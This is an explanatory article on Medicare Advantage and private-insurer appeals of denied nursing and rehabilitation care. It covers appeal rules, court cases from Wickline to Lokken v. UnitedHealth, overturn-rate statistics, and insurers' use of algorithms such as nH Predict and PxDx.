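If Ruth loses, she has 60 days to ask the reviewer to look again, and the reviewer must answer within 14 days. After that she can go to a judge, but while she waits she has to pay for the care herself or go home. Frances Walter waited more than a year for her ruling. Dolores Millam lost before the outside reviewer and then won in full before a judge, so an independent reviewer's decision isn't a perfect test of whether the insurer was right.

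The fast appeal dates from 2003 and came out of the settlement of a class action, *Grijalva v. Shalala*, in which the government agreed to propose independent review of decisions to end care. The original proposal would have given patients at least four days' warning, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), but the final rule gave them two.

Until 2025, a Medicare Advantage member who missed the noon deadline had to appeal to the plan that had ended the coverage. A member who went home by the date coverage ended lost the right to a fast appeal. CMS (2024) changed both rules, so late appeals now go to the independent reviewer, and members who leave keep their right to a fast appeal. Medicare's page on fast appeals still has the old advice for late filers, which is to ask their plan.

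### State laws and *Rush v. Moran*

Outside Medicare, patients' right to external review comes mainly from the states. Before the 1990s, most people who lost an internal appeal could only sue or give up. During the backlash against managed care, legislatures began requiring insurers to accept an independent doctor's decision, and by 2002 about forty states had some form of external review.

It wasn't clear that these laws could cover insurance people got through work, because ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state laws that affect employer health plans. Debra Moran, who belonged to an Illinois HMO called Rush Prudential through her husband's job, brought the case that settled the question. Her doctor supported an unconventional shoulder operation by a surgeon outside the network, but Rush would approve only a standard one.

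Illinois law required an HMO to submit such a disagreement to an independent physician and pay if that physician found the treatment necessary. Rush didn't arrange the review. Moran paid about $95,000 for the surgery herself, a state court ordered the review, and the reviewer agreed with her. Rush still refused to pay, arguing that ERISA had displaced the Illinois law.

In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Moran. ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance, and the majority held that Illinois's external review law was one of them. The dissenters thought that Illinois had in effect created a new remedy, when Congress had meant ERISA's remedies to be the only ones. The majority saw the review as closer to a second medical opinion.

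The ruling didn't help people in health plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds, because state insurance laws don't apply to those plans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 filled most of that gap by requiring nearly all private health plans to offer external review of disputes about medical judgment. It also set minimum standards for states that run their own systems. Plans that already existed in 2010 and have changed little since are exempt.

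California's experience suggests that external review can be useful but that few people use it. The state's Department of Managed Health Care has reported in recent years that roughly seven in ten patients who go through its independent medical review get the treatment they wanted, sometimes because the insurer gives in before the reviewer rules. But it handles only a few thousand of these cases a year, while the plans it regulates cover close to 30 million people.

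### What happens to 1,000 requests

The best figures on appeals over post-acute care come from two reports that the federal health department's inspector general issued in June 2026. They cover requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers that together enroll 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests for nursing-facility admission. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

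HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives lower overturn rates for the more expensive facilities, at 36% for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The table combines the denial and overturn rates with KFF's appeal rates to show what would happen to 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Type of facility | Denied | Appealed | Overturned | Never appealed |
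|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 22 | 21 | 98 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 540 | 167 | 72 | 373 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 | 416 |

Of the 120 nursing-facility denials, 21 were overturned on appeal, one was upheld, and 98 were never appealed. Long-term acute care hospitals have a much lower overturn rate, but per 1,000 requests they have four times as many reversals and four times as many denials that were never appealed.

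naviHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities, 14%, was above average, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. The company was also stricter than others about the costlier facilities. Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives its denial rates as 73% for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation.

Denial rates differed most between people who already lived in a nursing home and everyone else. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled care from the first group and 11% from the second. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) reports that some insurers explained that these residents could go back to their nursing homes and get occasional nursing or therapy there. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people,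 suspects that the plans' real reason was cost. Its summary also reports that for-profit insurers denied 13% of nursing-facility requests and nonprofits 8%.

Even successful appeals were slow. Decisions took six days on average, and 17% took ten or more. Expedited appeals must be decided within three days, so many of these appeals must have been either on the slower schedule or late.

The HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) recommended that CMS, which runs Medicare, collect data on individual requests and find out why so many nursing-facility denials are overturned on appeal. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, and HHS OIG lists the two in the companion report as open and unimplemented.

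### What an overturn rate can show

If each reversal means that the insurer was wrong, the appeal figures show only that between 21 (about 17%) and 119 (99%) of the 120 nursing-facility denials were wrong. The upper limit is 119 because only one denial is known to be sound, the one upheld on appeal.

The same overturn rate can reflect very different numbers of wrongful denials, depending on which patients appeal. Suppose patients appeal 22 of 120 denials and win 21, an overturn rate of 95%. If they mostly appealed when their case was obviously strong, there might be only 15 wrongful denials among the other 98, for a total of 36. If they instead decided at random whether to appeal, the other 98 would probably be wrong at a similar rate, and about 93 of them would be wrongful.

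The strength of a case only partly determines whether anyone appeals a denial. A hospital that wants to free a bed may appeal on a patient's behalf, and it will tend to choose cases it expects to win. But people also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that questions about denials made up nearly a third of calls to its helpline last year, often from people who didn't know how to start an appeal.

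Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, made a similar point in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). Older people with cognitive decline may need nursing care more than most patients, but they may also find it especially hard to appeal. The relatives who step in are often new to the system and in the middle of a family crisis.

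Some evidence suggests that denials in general are much more often correct than the ones that are appealed. Medicare Advantage plans overturned 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016 (AHA, 2018). When the inspector general later had experts check a random sample of prior authorization denials, they judged 13% to be errors, according to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022). The two figures come from different years and cover every kind of care, so the 13% can't be assumed to hold for nursing homes. But the gap is wide enough to make the overturn rate a bad substitute for the error rate among all denials.

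A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer misjudged the case. AHIP, the insurers' association, told Connole that the inspector general hadn't separated clinical denials from administrative ones, such as those for missing paperwork. It said insurers often reverse a denial because the provider has sent information missing from the original request.

This objection is fair, but it is a weaker defense of insurers than it might seem. If a patient qualified for care all along and the request lacked a therapy note, the reviewer may have done nothing wrong, but the patient still waited about six days for a bed. Many of the 98 patients who didn't appeal presumably had notes missing too, and nobody went back to get those notes. Insurers also partly control how complete requests are. In April 2022, naviHealth told the staff who took requests by phone not to "guide providers or give providers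 answers to the questions," according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The instruction would prevent coaching but could also leave a request incomplete.

KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' star ratings. Medicare publishes these ratings to help people choose plans, and they affect what plans are paid. An insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to the independent reviewer, and if the reviewer disagrees, that counts against the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to deny freely and reverse any denial that is appealed. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. Its reviewers seem unlikely to have been wrong that consistently, and a policy of conceding appeals would explain the figure at least as well.

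A low overturn rate is also hard to interpret. Overturn rates for rehabilitation denials ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer with the 14% rate may make better initial decisions, or it may be more reluctant to reverse them because it is reviewing its own work. Yaver proposes that insurers give a reason for every reversal, which would at least distinguish mistakes from reversals due to missing documents or changes in a patient's condition.

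UnitedHealth published an audit in November 2026 that found minor problems in how it writes its medical policies. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) points out that the auditors didn't evaluate how the company applies those policies to patients.

### The "90% error rate"

The best-known claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from the class action that patients' families filed against UnitedHealth in 2023. The complaint bases that rate on patients having won more than 90% of appeals against the denials, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On these figures, out of every 10,000 denials, patients appealed about 20 and won about 18, and nobody tested the rest.

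Even a complete set of appeals wouldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, while the reviewer decides whether the patient still needs daily skilled care. If the software predicts 17 days and a patient needs 20, the forecast was fairly close, but ending coverage on day 17 was still wrong. If it predicts 30 days for someone who recovers in 12, the forecast was bad, but the patient goes home early and has nothing to appeal.

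Since nH Predict mainly forecasts how long patients will stay, appeals against the end of a stay are more relevant than appeals over admission. Patients win a much smaller share of these end-of-stay appeals. Acentra Health is one of two companies that review them for Medicare. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) reports that Acentra sided with the patient in 48% of appeals from Medicare Advantage members whose nursing coverage was ending. That figure includes plans that don't use naviHealth and leaves out patients who lost at this stage but later won before a judge.

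An insurer that has two days to prepare and loses 48% of appeals isn't doing well. But that rate is far below 90%, and it still covers only the patients who appealed.

LeadingAge uses the newer admission figures to draw much the same conclusion as the lawsuit. Citing the 97% overturn rate, it asks why plans can keep using contractors whose algorithms "get the decision wrong with this level of frequency." The 97% covers only denials that patients appealed, and it isn't clear how much the algorithm contributed to those denials. A more defensible criticism is that naviHealth's denials were rarely upheld on appeal, and that UnitedHealth has published no evidence that the unchallenged ones were better.

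### Winning more than once

Winning a fast appeal only entitles a patient to stay past one date. The plan can send another notice a few days later, with another noon deadline. Acentra Health, which reviews these appeals, reported in *Case Review Connections* (2025) that 26% of appeals from Medicare Advantage members between November 2024 and January 2025 were repeats, compared with 10% of those from people in traditional Medicare. Medicare Advantage members filed 89% of the nursing-home appeals Acentra received, though they made up 51% of the Medicare population.

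Appeals of all kinds had also risen by 198% since August 2019, while the number of people in Medicare grew by 10%. More patients may have learned that they could appeal, but that wouldn't explain why so many of the appeals came from private plans.

Repeated notices favor the plan because Ruth has to win every appeal. If she had a 48% chance in each one and the results were independent, her chance of winning three in a row would be 11%. Her real odds would probably be better, since a patient with one strong case is likely to have another, but she could also miss a deadline or get too tired to keep going.

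A second notice would be reasonable if the patient had recovered since the first. Acentra found that patients often have serious trouble moving around when they get a first notice, and that their mobility is even worse when they get a repeat. This makes it hard to argue that most of them had recovered, though it doesn't prove that they were getting worse, because patients who receive several notices may have been sicker from the start. Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026) lists among the causes of repeat appeals poor record-keeping by nursing homes and plans that "rely on timelines rather than individualized clinical review."

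Since January 2025, a plan that tries again to end coverage after losing an appeal has had to describe the specific changes in the patient's condition since that appeal, under the instructions in *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1*. This rule is sensible because a patient's condition doesn't change just because a forecast date has passed. But the plan gives this explanation only to patients who appeal again, so someone who is worn out by the first appeal and goes home after the second notice will never see it.

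Nobody outside the insurers knows how often patients who win an appeal receive another termination notice. In July 2026, two members of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients this had happened to and how soon the new notice came.

### Predicting who will appeal

In December 2022, some UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how AI might help naviHealth. At a follow-up meeting in January, the group noted a "high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. According to emails the subcommittee obtained, the group wanted to make "the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals. It discussed using machine learning on past appeals to flag new cases likely to be appealed.

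The project could have an innocent purpose. Past reversals are some of the best evidence an insurer has about its own mistakes, and reviewers could use a model trained on them to learn which kinds of denial to stop making. The emails partly support that reading. The group talked about collecting better clinical information at the start, and one participant thought that naviHealth's checklist for providers already helped.

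The subcommittee's staff were more suspicious, pointing out that the plan was to flag cases likely to be appealed, which aren't the same as cases likely to be wrong. The emails also mention changing the clinical review process "to change the outcome of the appeal," which could mean approving more patients or writing denials that are harder to overturn. The report doesn't establish that UnitedHealthcare ever built the model. CVS planned a model to predict the volume of appeals in 2020 and called it a top priority, but never used it.

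Such a model could make an insurer look much better without helping the patients who most need it. Suppose an insurer could identify in advance the 21 nursing-facility patients per 1,000 who would appeal and win, and approved their requests. It would then deny 99 requests, face one appeal and win it. A regulator would see its overturn rate fall from 95% to zero. The 21 patients would get their care without a six-day wait. But the 98 who were never going to appeal would still be denied, and the main public sign that their denials might be wrong would be gone.

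### Appeals written by AI

Patients have started to use AI too. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool by the software engineer Holden Karau, drafts an appeal from the patient's denial letter, and the company Claimable launched a paid service in 2024. A language model can find the relevant clause in a plan's policy, cite medical studies and write a respectable letter in minutes. Success rates from such services should be read with the same caution as insurers' overturn rates, because they cover only patients who chose to appeal.

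If these tools lead more people to appeal, some of the 98 untested denials will be reviewed. The overturn rate might well fall as weaker cases come in, but that would not be evidence that insurers had improved. Insurers could also respond by using software to read the appeal letters. The senators' letter to UnitedHealthcare cites an article by Michelle Mello and colleagues whose title calls the use of AI in utilization review an "arms race."

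A well-written letter helps most when the patient has to make the argument, as in an ordinary internal appeal, but it can't replace a therapy note that the nursing home never wrote. It matters less in a fast appeal, because Ruth can start one by phone and the plan has the burden of proof. It would help her more to have someone read the notice with her on day 15 and make sure she called before noon the next day.

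## Court cases against insurers and reviewers

An appeal can make an insurer pay for care, but it can't compensate a patient for harm she suffered by going without it. Suppose Ruth goes home on day 17, falls on her stairs and breaks the other hip. If she later wins her appeal, the insurer will owe her for any nursing days she paid for herself. To be compensated for the second broken hip, she would have to sue her doctor, the company that reviewed her stay, or the insurer. Courts have disagreed since the 1980s about which of the three should pay, and many patients have been unable to recover anything from any of them.

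### The doctor who didn't protest

Lois Wickline was covered by Medi-Cal, California's program for people with low incomes. In January 1977 a surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, replaced a blocked section of her main artery with a synthetic graft. She developed a clot and needed two more operations, so Polonsky asked Medi-Cal for eight more days in the hospital. A nurse reviewer doubted the request and phoned a physician consultant for the program, who approved four. Polonsky didn't request more time, and Wickline went home after the four days. Within weeks she had lost her right leg. Polonsky later testified that she would have kept it if she had stayed the full eight days.

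In *Wickline v. State* (1986), a California appeals court threw out a jury verdict against the state. The judges reasoned that the decision to discharge a patient belongs to the treating doctor, and that a doctor who "complies without protest" with a payer's limit, against his own judgment, is still responsible for the patient. But Wickline hadn't sued her doctor, Polonsky, and the medical witnesses agreed that discharging her had met the usual standard of practice. Although the court had assigned him the responsibility, he owed her no damages, and she was left without compensation.

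The judges said a payer could still be liable if the harm came from a defect in how it designed or ran its cost controls, for example if it unreasonably ignored a doctor's appeal. Doctors who kept quiet therefore took on risk, some of which they might have shifted to the payer by arguing with the reviewer.

Another California court soon narrowed the ruling. Howard Wilson entered a Los Angeles hospital in March 1983 with major depression, drug dependency and anorexia, and his doctor wanted him to stay for three or four weeks. After about ten days, a review company working for his insurer refused to approve a longer stay. Wilson couldn't pay for the hospital himself, so he left, and about three weeks later he killed himself.

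The trial judge relied on *Wickline* to dismiss the suit by Wilson's family. The appeals court revived it in *Wilson v. Blue Cross* (1990), holding that the broad remarks about doctors in *Wickline* were not binding. Under ordinary injury law, more than one party can be liable for a harm if the conduct of each was a "substantial factor" in causing it. Wilson's doctor had testified that he would have kept Wilson in the hospital if the insurer had continued to pay. The policy also promised up to 30 days of inpatient care and didn't mention this kind of review.

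After *Wilson*, a review company in California could be held liable even if the doctor had not objected to its decision. But the ruling was based on state law, and most insured Americans of working age had coverage through an employer, where a federal law restricted such suits.

### ERISA's shield

ERISA preempts, or displaces, many state laws and gives patients few remedies in their place. A member of an employer plan can sue for the benefits the plan owed and sometimes for legal fees, but not for an injury, lost wages or punitive damages.

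Florence Corcoran worked for a telephone company in Louisiana and had a high-risk pregnancy in 1989. Her doctor wanted her hospitalized for the last part of it, and another obstetrician had warned the employer against refusing. United HealthCare, which reviewed care for the employer's plan, approved ten hours a day of home nursing instead. The fetus went into distress and died while no nurse was on duty.

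In *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted that United had made a medical decision. But because United made it while deciding what the plan would pay for, the court held that ERISA displaced the Corcorans' wrongful-death claim. The judges wrote that the Corcorans had "no remedy, state or federal" for what may have been a serious mistake, and they suggested that Congress reconsider the law.

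Texas tried to create its own remedy with a 1997 law that required health insurers to use ordinary care in making treatment decisions and let patients sue them if they didn't. Two of the resulting cases reached the Supreme Court together as *Aetna v. Davila* (2004). Aetna wouldn't pay for the arthritis drug that Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed, so he took a cheaper one and had a reaction that put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad's surgeon wanted her to stay in the hospital longer than the standard one day after a hysterectomy, but a Cigna discharge nurse decided that one day was enough. Calad went home, developed complications and had to return.

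All nine justices ruled for the insurers. The Court held that both patients were complaining about a plan's refusal of a benefit, for which ERISA provides the only remedy. It said Davila and Calad could have paid for the care and then sought reimbursement, or asked a judge for an emergency order. To seek an order, Calad would have had to find a lawyer from her hospital bed within a day. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the outcome but joined the judges asking Congress to act. Both houses had passed bills in 2001 to let more patients sue, but they never agreed on a common version.

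The Texas law still applies to people outside ERISA, such as those who buy their own insurance or work for a government or a church. For everyone else, an insurer that wrongly refuses care risks little more than the price of the care. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $16,000 nursing stay to 100 members of employer plans, and ten of them challenge the refusal and win. The insurer pays $160,000, keeps $1.44 million, and owes nothing more if one of the other 90 loses a leg as a result.

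Congress limited the remedies because employers don't have to offer health insurance, and a single set of rules with predictable costs encourages them to do so. Large jury awards would also raise premiums for everyone in the plan. These are fair arguments against unlimited damages, but they don't justify letting a company profit from its mistakes. The external review that the Supreme Court upheld in *Rush v. Moran* reduces that profit a little because it can force an insurer to pay for care, but the reviewer can't award damages either.

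### Paying people to refuse care

A jury can be very hard on an insurer that ERISA doesn't protect. Nelene Fox, a Californian with advanced breast cancer, wanted high-dose chemotherapy followed by a transplant of her own bone marrow. Her HMO, Health Net, refused to cover the treatment, calling it experimental. Her family and friends raised more than $200,000 to pay for it, but she died in April 1993. Her husband worked for a school district, so the family could sue under state law.

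That December, in *Fox v. Health Net*, a jury awarded about $89 million, including $77 million in punitive damages. Jurors had heard that a Health Net executive involved in the refusal received bonuses linked to holding down costs. The two sides later settled for much less, but other insurers had noticed the verdict, and many started covering the treatment. Tens of thousands of women eventually had it. By 2000, randomized trials had found that women with advanced breast cancer lived no longer with the transplant than with standard chemotherapy, and the transplant was considerably more dangerous.

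So Health Net was probably right that the treatment would not have helped. The verdict was not absurd, though, because nobody had the trial results in 1993 and the jury was also judging how the company had reached its decision. An official who earns more by refusing care will sometimes be right to refuse it, but patients can't tell when. Still, the case shows that the size of a verdict is not good evidence that the care would have worked.

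The Supreme Court considered doctors' financial incentives in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000). Cynthia Herdrich belonged to an Illinois HMO owned by its doctors, who shared any money left at the end of the year. One of them, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass in Herdrich's abdomen. Pegram had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at one of the HMO's own facilities, more than 50 miles away, instead of ordering one at the local hospital. Herdrich's appendix burst during the wait.

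Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that the year-end payments violated ERISA's requirement that people who run benefit plans act solely in members' interest. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice David Souter wrote that "inducement to ration care goes to the very point of any HMO scheme," and that judges had no good way to separate acceptable incentives from unacceptable ones. Pegram had decided what Herdrich needed and what the plan would cover at the same time. The Court held that such mixed decisions fall outside ERISA's duty of loyalty. They remain subject to malpractice law.

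Under *Pegram* and *Davila* together, a patient can sue for the injury when their own HMO doctor skimps on care, but can usually recover only the benefit when a distant reviewer refuses the care. This is odd, because the reviewer has never examined the patient and knows less, yet faces less liability. The two rulings also mean that a target like naviHealth's would be hard to attack under ERISA merely for rewarding shorter stays. naviHealth scored case managers on how closely stays matched the forecast.

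### Guidelines on trial

Patients who couldn't challenge the incentives in court sometimes challenged the day counts used to limit hospital stays. In *Batas v. Prudential* (2001), members of Prudential health plans in New York alleged that the company had promised to cover medically necessary hospital care but then applied Milliman's day counts. An appeals court let them pursue claims for breach of contract and deceptive practices. In 2007 the courts refused to let the case go forward as a class action, because whether each patient had needed more days depended on that patient's chart. That left patients to sue individually, which few people will do over a few days in a hospital.

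Two Houston pediatricians, Thomas Cleary and William Riley, sued Milliman in 2000 because the firm had listed them as contributors to its pediatric guidelines. They said they hadn't written the guidelines and that they considered them dangerous. The suit was over the use of their names, and no patient stood to recover anything from it.

Doctors had more success as a group. Their suits against the largest insurers, which the courts combined in Miami, included complaints about rigid guidelines. Aetna and Cigna settled in 2003 and agreed to define medical necessity by generally accepted standards of medical practice.

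The same phrase was central to *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, the most ambitious case about guidelines so far. United Behavioral Health (UBH) is the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages mental health and addiction benefits. Members of employer plans sued UBH in 2014, arguing that their plans covered treatment consistent with generally accepted standards and that UBH's guidelines were much narrower than those standards.

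After a ten-day trial, Judge Joseph Spero ruled for the patients in 2019. He found that the guidelines covered enough care to get someone through a crisis but neglected the underlying illness. He also found that money had influenced the guidelines. UBH's clinicians had wanted to adopt the American Society of Addiction Medicine's criteria, but its finance department could in effect veto the change. In 2020 he ordered UBH to reprocess about 67,000 denied claims.

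The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed most of this in a short decision in March 2022. It replaced that decision with a longer one in January 2023, then with a third in August. In the final version, the judges held that a plan can refuse to cover care that falls short of accepted standards without promising to cover all care that meets them. They also held that the class could not seek reprocessing without showing that its members might be owed benefits. They left the trial court to decide part of the claim about UBH's duty of loyalty, and the two sides continued to dispute how much of that claim remained.

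The ruling gives insurers considerable room to set stricter limits than the profession does, if the plan documents give them that discretion. Patients whose claims UBH had denied got little from nearly a decade of litigation, which may have done more for people who needed treatment later. UBH had already begun to replace its guidelines with those of outside medical groups in 2019, and the following year California made such criteria mandatory for many insurers.

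### The promise in UnitedHealthcare's documents

The main lawsuit over nH Predict, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, also depends on the wording of a plan. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, recounts the story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members' families filed the suit in November 2023, and it made the "90% error rate" famous.

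A Medicare patient must normally finish every stage of appeal before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused them because people who have to pay for care or go without it while they wait can suffer harm that a later payment won't repair. He also relied on allegations that UnitedHealth sends a new denial whenever a patient wins, and that it pays the few claims that get near the end of the process so that none ever reaches a judge. He had to accept these allegations as true at that stage of the case, and UnitedHealth denies both.

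Preemption was the bigger obstacle. ERISA doesn't govern Medicare plans, but Medicare has a similar preemption rule. Before 2003, federal standards for private Medicare plans displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with them. In 2003, Congress removed that limit, so the standards now displace any state law on the same subject, except laws on licensing and solvency.

Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this ground. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for instance, he would have had to judge whether it was reasonable to deny the care and to use nH Predict in doing so, but federal rules already govern what these plans must cover and how they make coverage decisions. The counts brought under state laws requiring insurers to handle claims reasonably failed for the same reason.

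Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The families allege that an algorithm made the decisions. A judge can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on what Medicare should cover. In June 2025, Judge Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider but confirmed that the claims concern only breaches of the plan documents.

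This is a narrow basis for the case, because the court doesn't need to decide whether nH Predict's forecasts are any good. UnitedHealth could lose if software made the decisions, even if every forecast was right, and could win if physicians made them, even if they decided badly. UnitedHealth could also remove the sentence from next year's documents, leaving future members to rely on federal rules about who may deny care, which they mostly can't enforce by suing for damages.

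### Whether a signature is a decision

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, whom earlier reports called case managers, may approve care but not deny it. Coordinators pass requests they can't approve to one of about 122 medical directors. The company repeats that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to help plan for discharge and schedule reviews of whether a stay should continue.

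On this account, the forecast marks a point at which to ask a question, as the Senate Finance Committee wanted its norms to do in 1972. That may accurately describe the formal procedure. But the date of a review matters when coordinators have a performance goal tied to the forecast, because coverage can end at a review. And in Frances Walter's case, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, a medical director cited the forecast as a reason to stop paying.

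In the memorandum, UnitedHealth also says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part before then. That roughly fits what two employees told Ross and Herman about the software's role in screening admissions. The company still maintains that no medical director ever relied on it to refuse an admission.

The dispute may come down to how much thought a physician must give a case to count as having decided it. If a medical director reads the chart, disagrees with the therapist and ends coverage on the predicted day, UnitedHealth kept its promise that a physician would decide, even if the director was wrong. The families have a good argument that the physician's role was a formality if the director signs whatever arrives on that day. The denial notice would look the same in both cases, so the families need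 to see what information the directors had, how long they spent and what their managers expected.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the cases of the patients named in the suit. It hoped to end the case if the answer was no. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused the request, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025).

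She then ruled on the families' requests for documents on March 9, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The order is the most detailed ruling so far on what an insurer must reveal about such an algorithm.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its development goals and expected benefits, whether the company meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who built it | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
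| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on using naviHealth for post-acute claims, and projected savings | Overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of its members | Nothing |
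| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Policies and training | Those for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Those for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Notices ending coverage | Staff involved in the notices for 300 members of the proposed class | Staff involved in all the others, who number in the thousands |

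Elkins's choices make sense for a contract case. The performance goals and projected savings are better evidence than the code of whether an algorithm displaced physicians. If the savings forecast in 2020 depended on stays falling to match the software's predictions, that would be strong evidence that executives expected the predictions to be binding.

But without the data, the families can't test the software itself. The case is unlikely to show how often nH Predict is right or whether the company retrained it on stays it had already cut short, the two questions that matter most to anyone building a similar system.

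The order's exclusion of the other two kinds of facility also matters, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rates were highest there. Elkins accepted a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in those facilities, and the families had no evidence to the contrary. To explain why she wanted documents from before 2019, she cited the Senate investigators' finding that UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials had more than doubled, but part of that increase came from the facilities her order leaves out.

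### What the families could win

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families present an unusual theory of damages. They argue that every member of the class paid too much, because they paid for a plan in which clinicians made the decisions and received one in which software did. They want UnitedHealth to return the difference, which they call a "price premium." Alternatively, they ask for compensation for the breach itself.

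The premium theory could avoid the problem that stopped the class in *Batas*, since nobody would have to review each patient's chart. But premiums are the wrong measure of the loss. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care, and a refund of part of a year's premium would hardly cover a few days of it. Many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond what they pay Medicare, so it isn't clear what a refund would mean for them.

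UnitedHealth has raised the filed-rate doctrine as a defense. This rule stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Private Medicare plans submit bids to the government each year, and the company says the rule covers its premiums. The families objected that UnitedHealth had known about their theory since 2023 and waited far too long to raise this defense. Elkins allowed the defense after a 41-minute hearing on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She didn't decide whether it is valid.

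### Humana and Cigna

Humana faces a similar suit because it also used naviHealth. JoAnne Barrows, an 86-year-old from Minnesota, broke her leg in 2021, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for six weeks. The complaint in *Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, alleges that Humana ended her coverage after about two weeks. The facts are nearly the same as in Dolores Millam's case, which involved a different insurer. If Barrows's lawyers can prove that Humana ended her coverage because of naviHealth's forecast, a jury would easily understand the mistake.

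Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares the test or procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to deny. Doctors could sign these denials in batches. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

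Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, and that it applies to inexpensive tests after the patient has had them, so nobody goes without care. Both points have some merit. If a test is useless for a given diagnosis, a doctor who studied the chart for ten minutes would usually reach the same decision. But a list can't account for a reason for the test that the billing code leaves out, and the patient gets the bill. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the system, it estimated that about 5% of patients would appeal.

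Suzanne Kisting-Leung had two ultrasounds because her doctor suspected ovarian cancer, and Cigna refused to pay for either, leaving her with a bill of several hundred dollars. She and other members sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, as in *Lokken*, the patients' best argument came from the plan documents, which assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed and rejected Cigna's view that this wording let an algorithm decide.

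Most of the members are in employer plans, so ERISA limits what they can recover. Kisting-Leung could recover roughly the price of two ultrasounds. Only a class action could make the sum large enough to matter to Cigna, and the class would again have to overcome the differences among patients' claims.

### Disclosure without timely relief

Lawsuits have been effective at making companies reveal how they make decisions. The public learned about UBH's finance department and the Health Net executive's bonuses because lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. By contrast, a patient who appeals gets a letter about only one case, and an outside reviewer sees only one chart. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had given the families in *Lokken* nearly 55,000 pages of documents, and Elkins then ordered it to produce more.

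Those pages go to the families' lawyers first. The public sees them only if someone files them in the open court record or uses them at trial, and a settlement could keep most of them private. The public had other, faster sources in this case. STAT published naviHealth's performance goals months before the suit began, and Senate investigators released their findings more than a year before Elkins's order.

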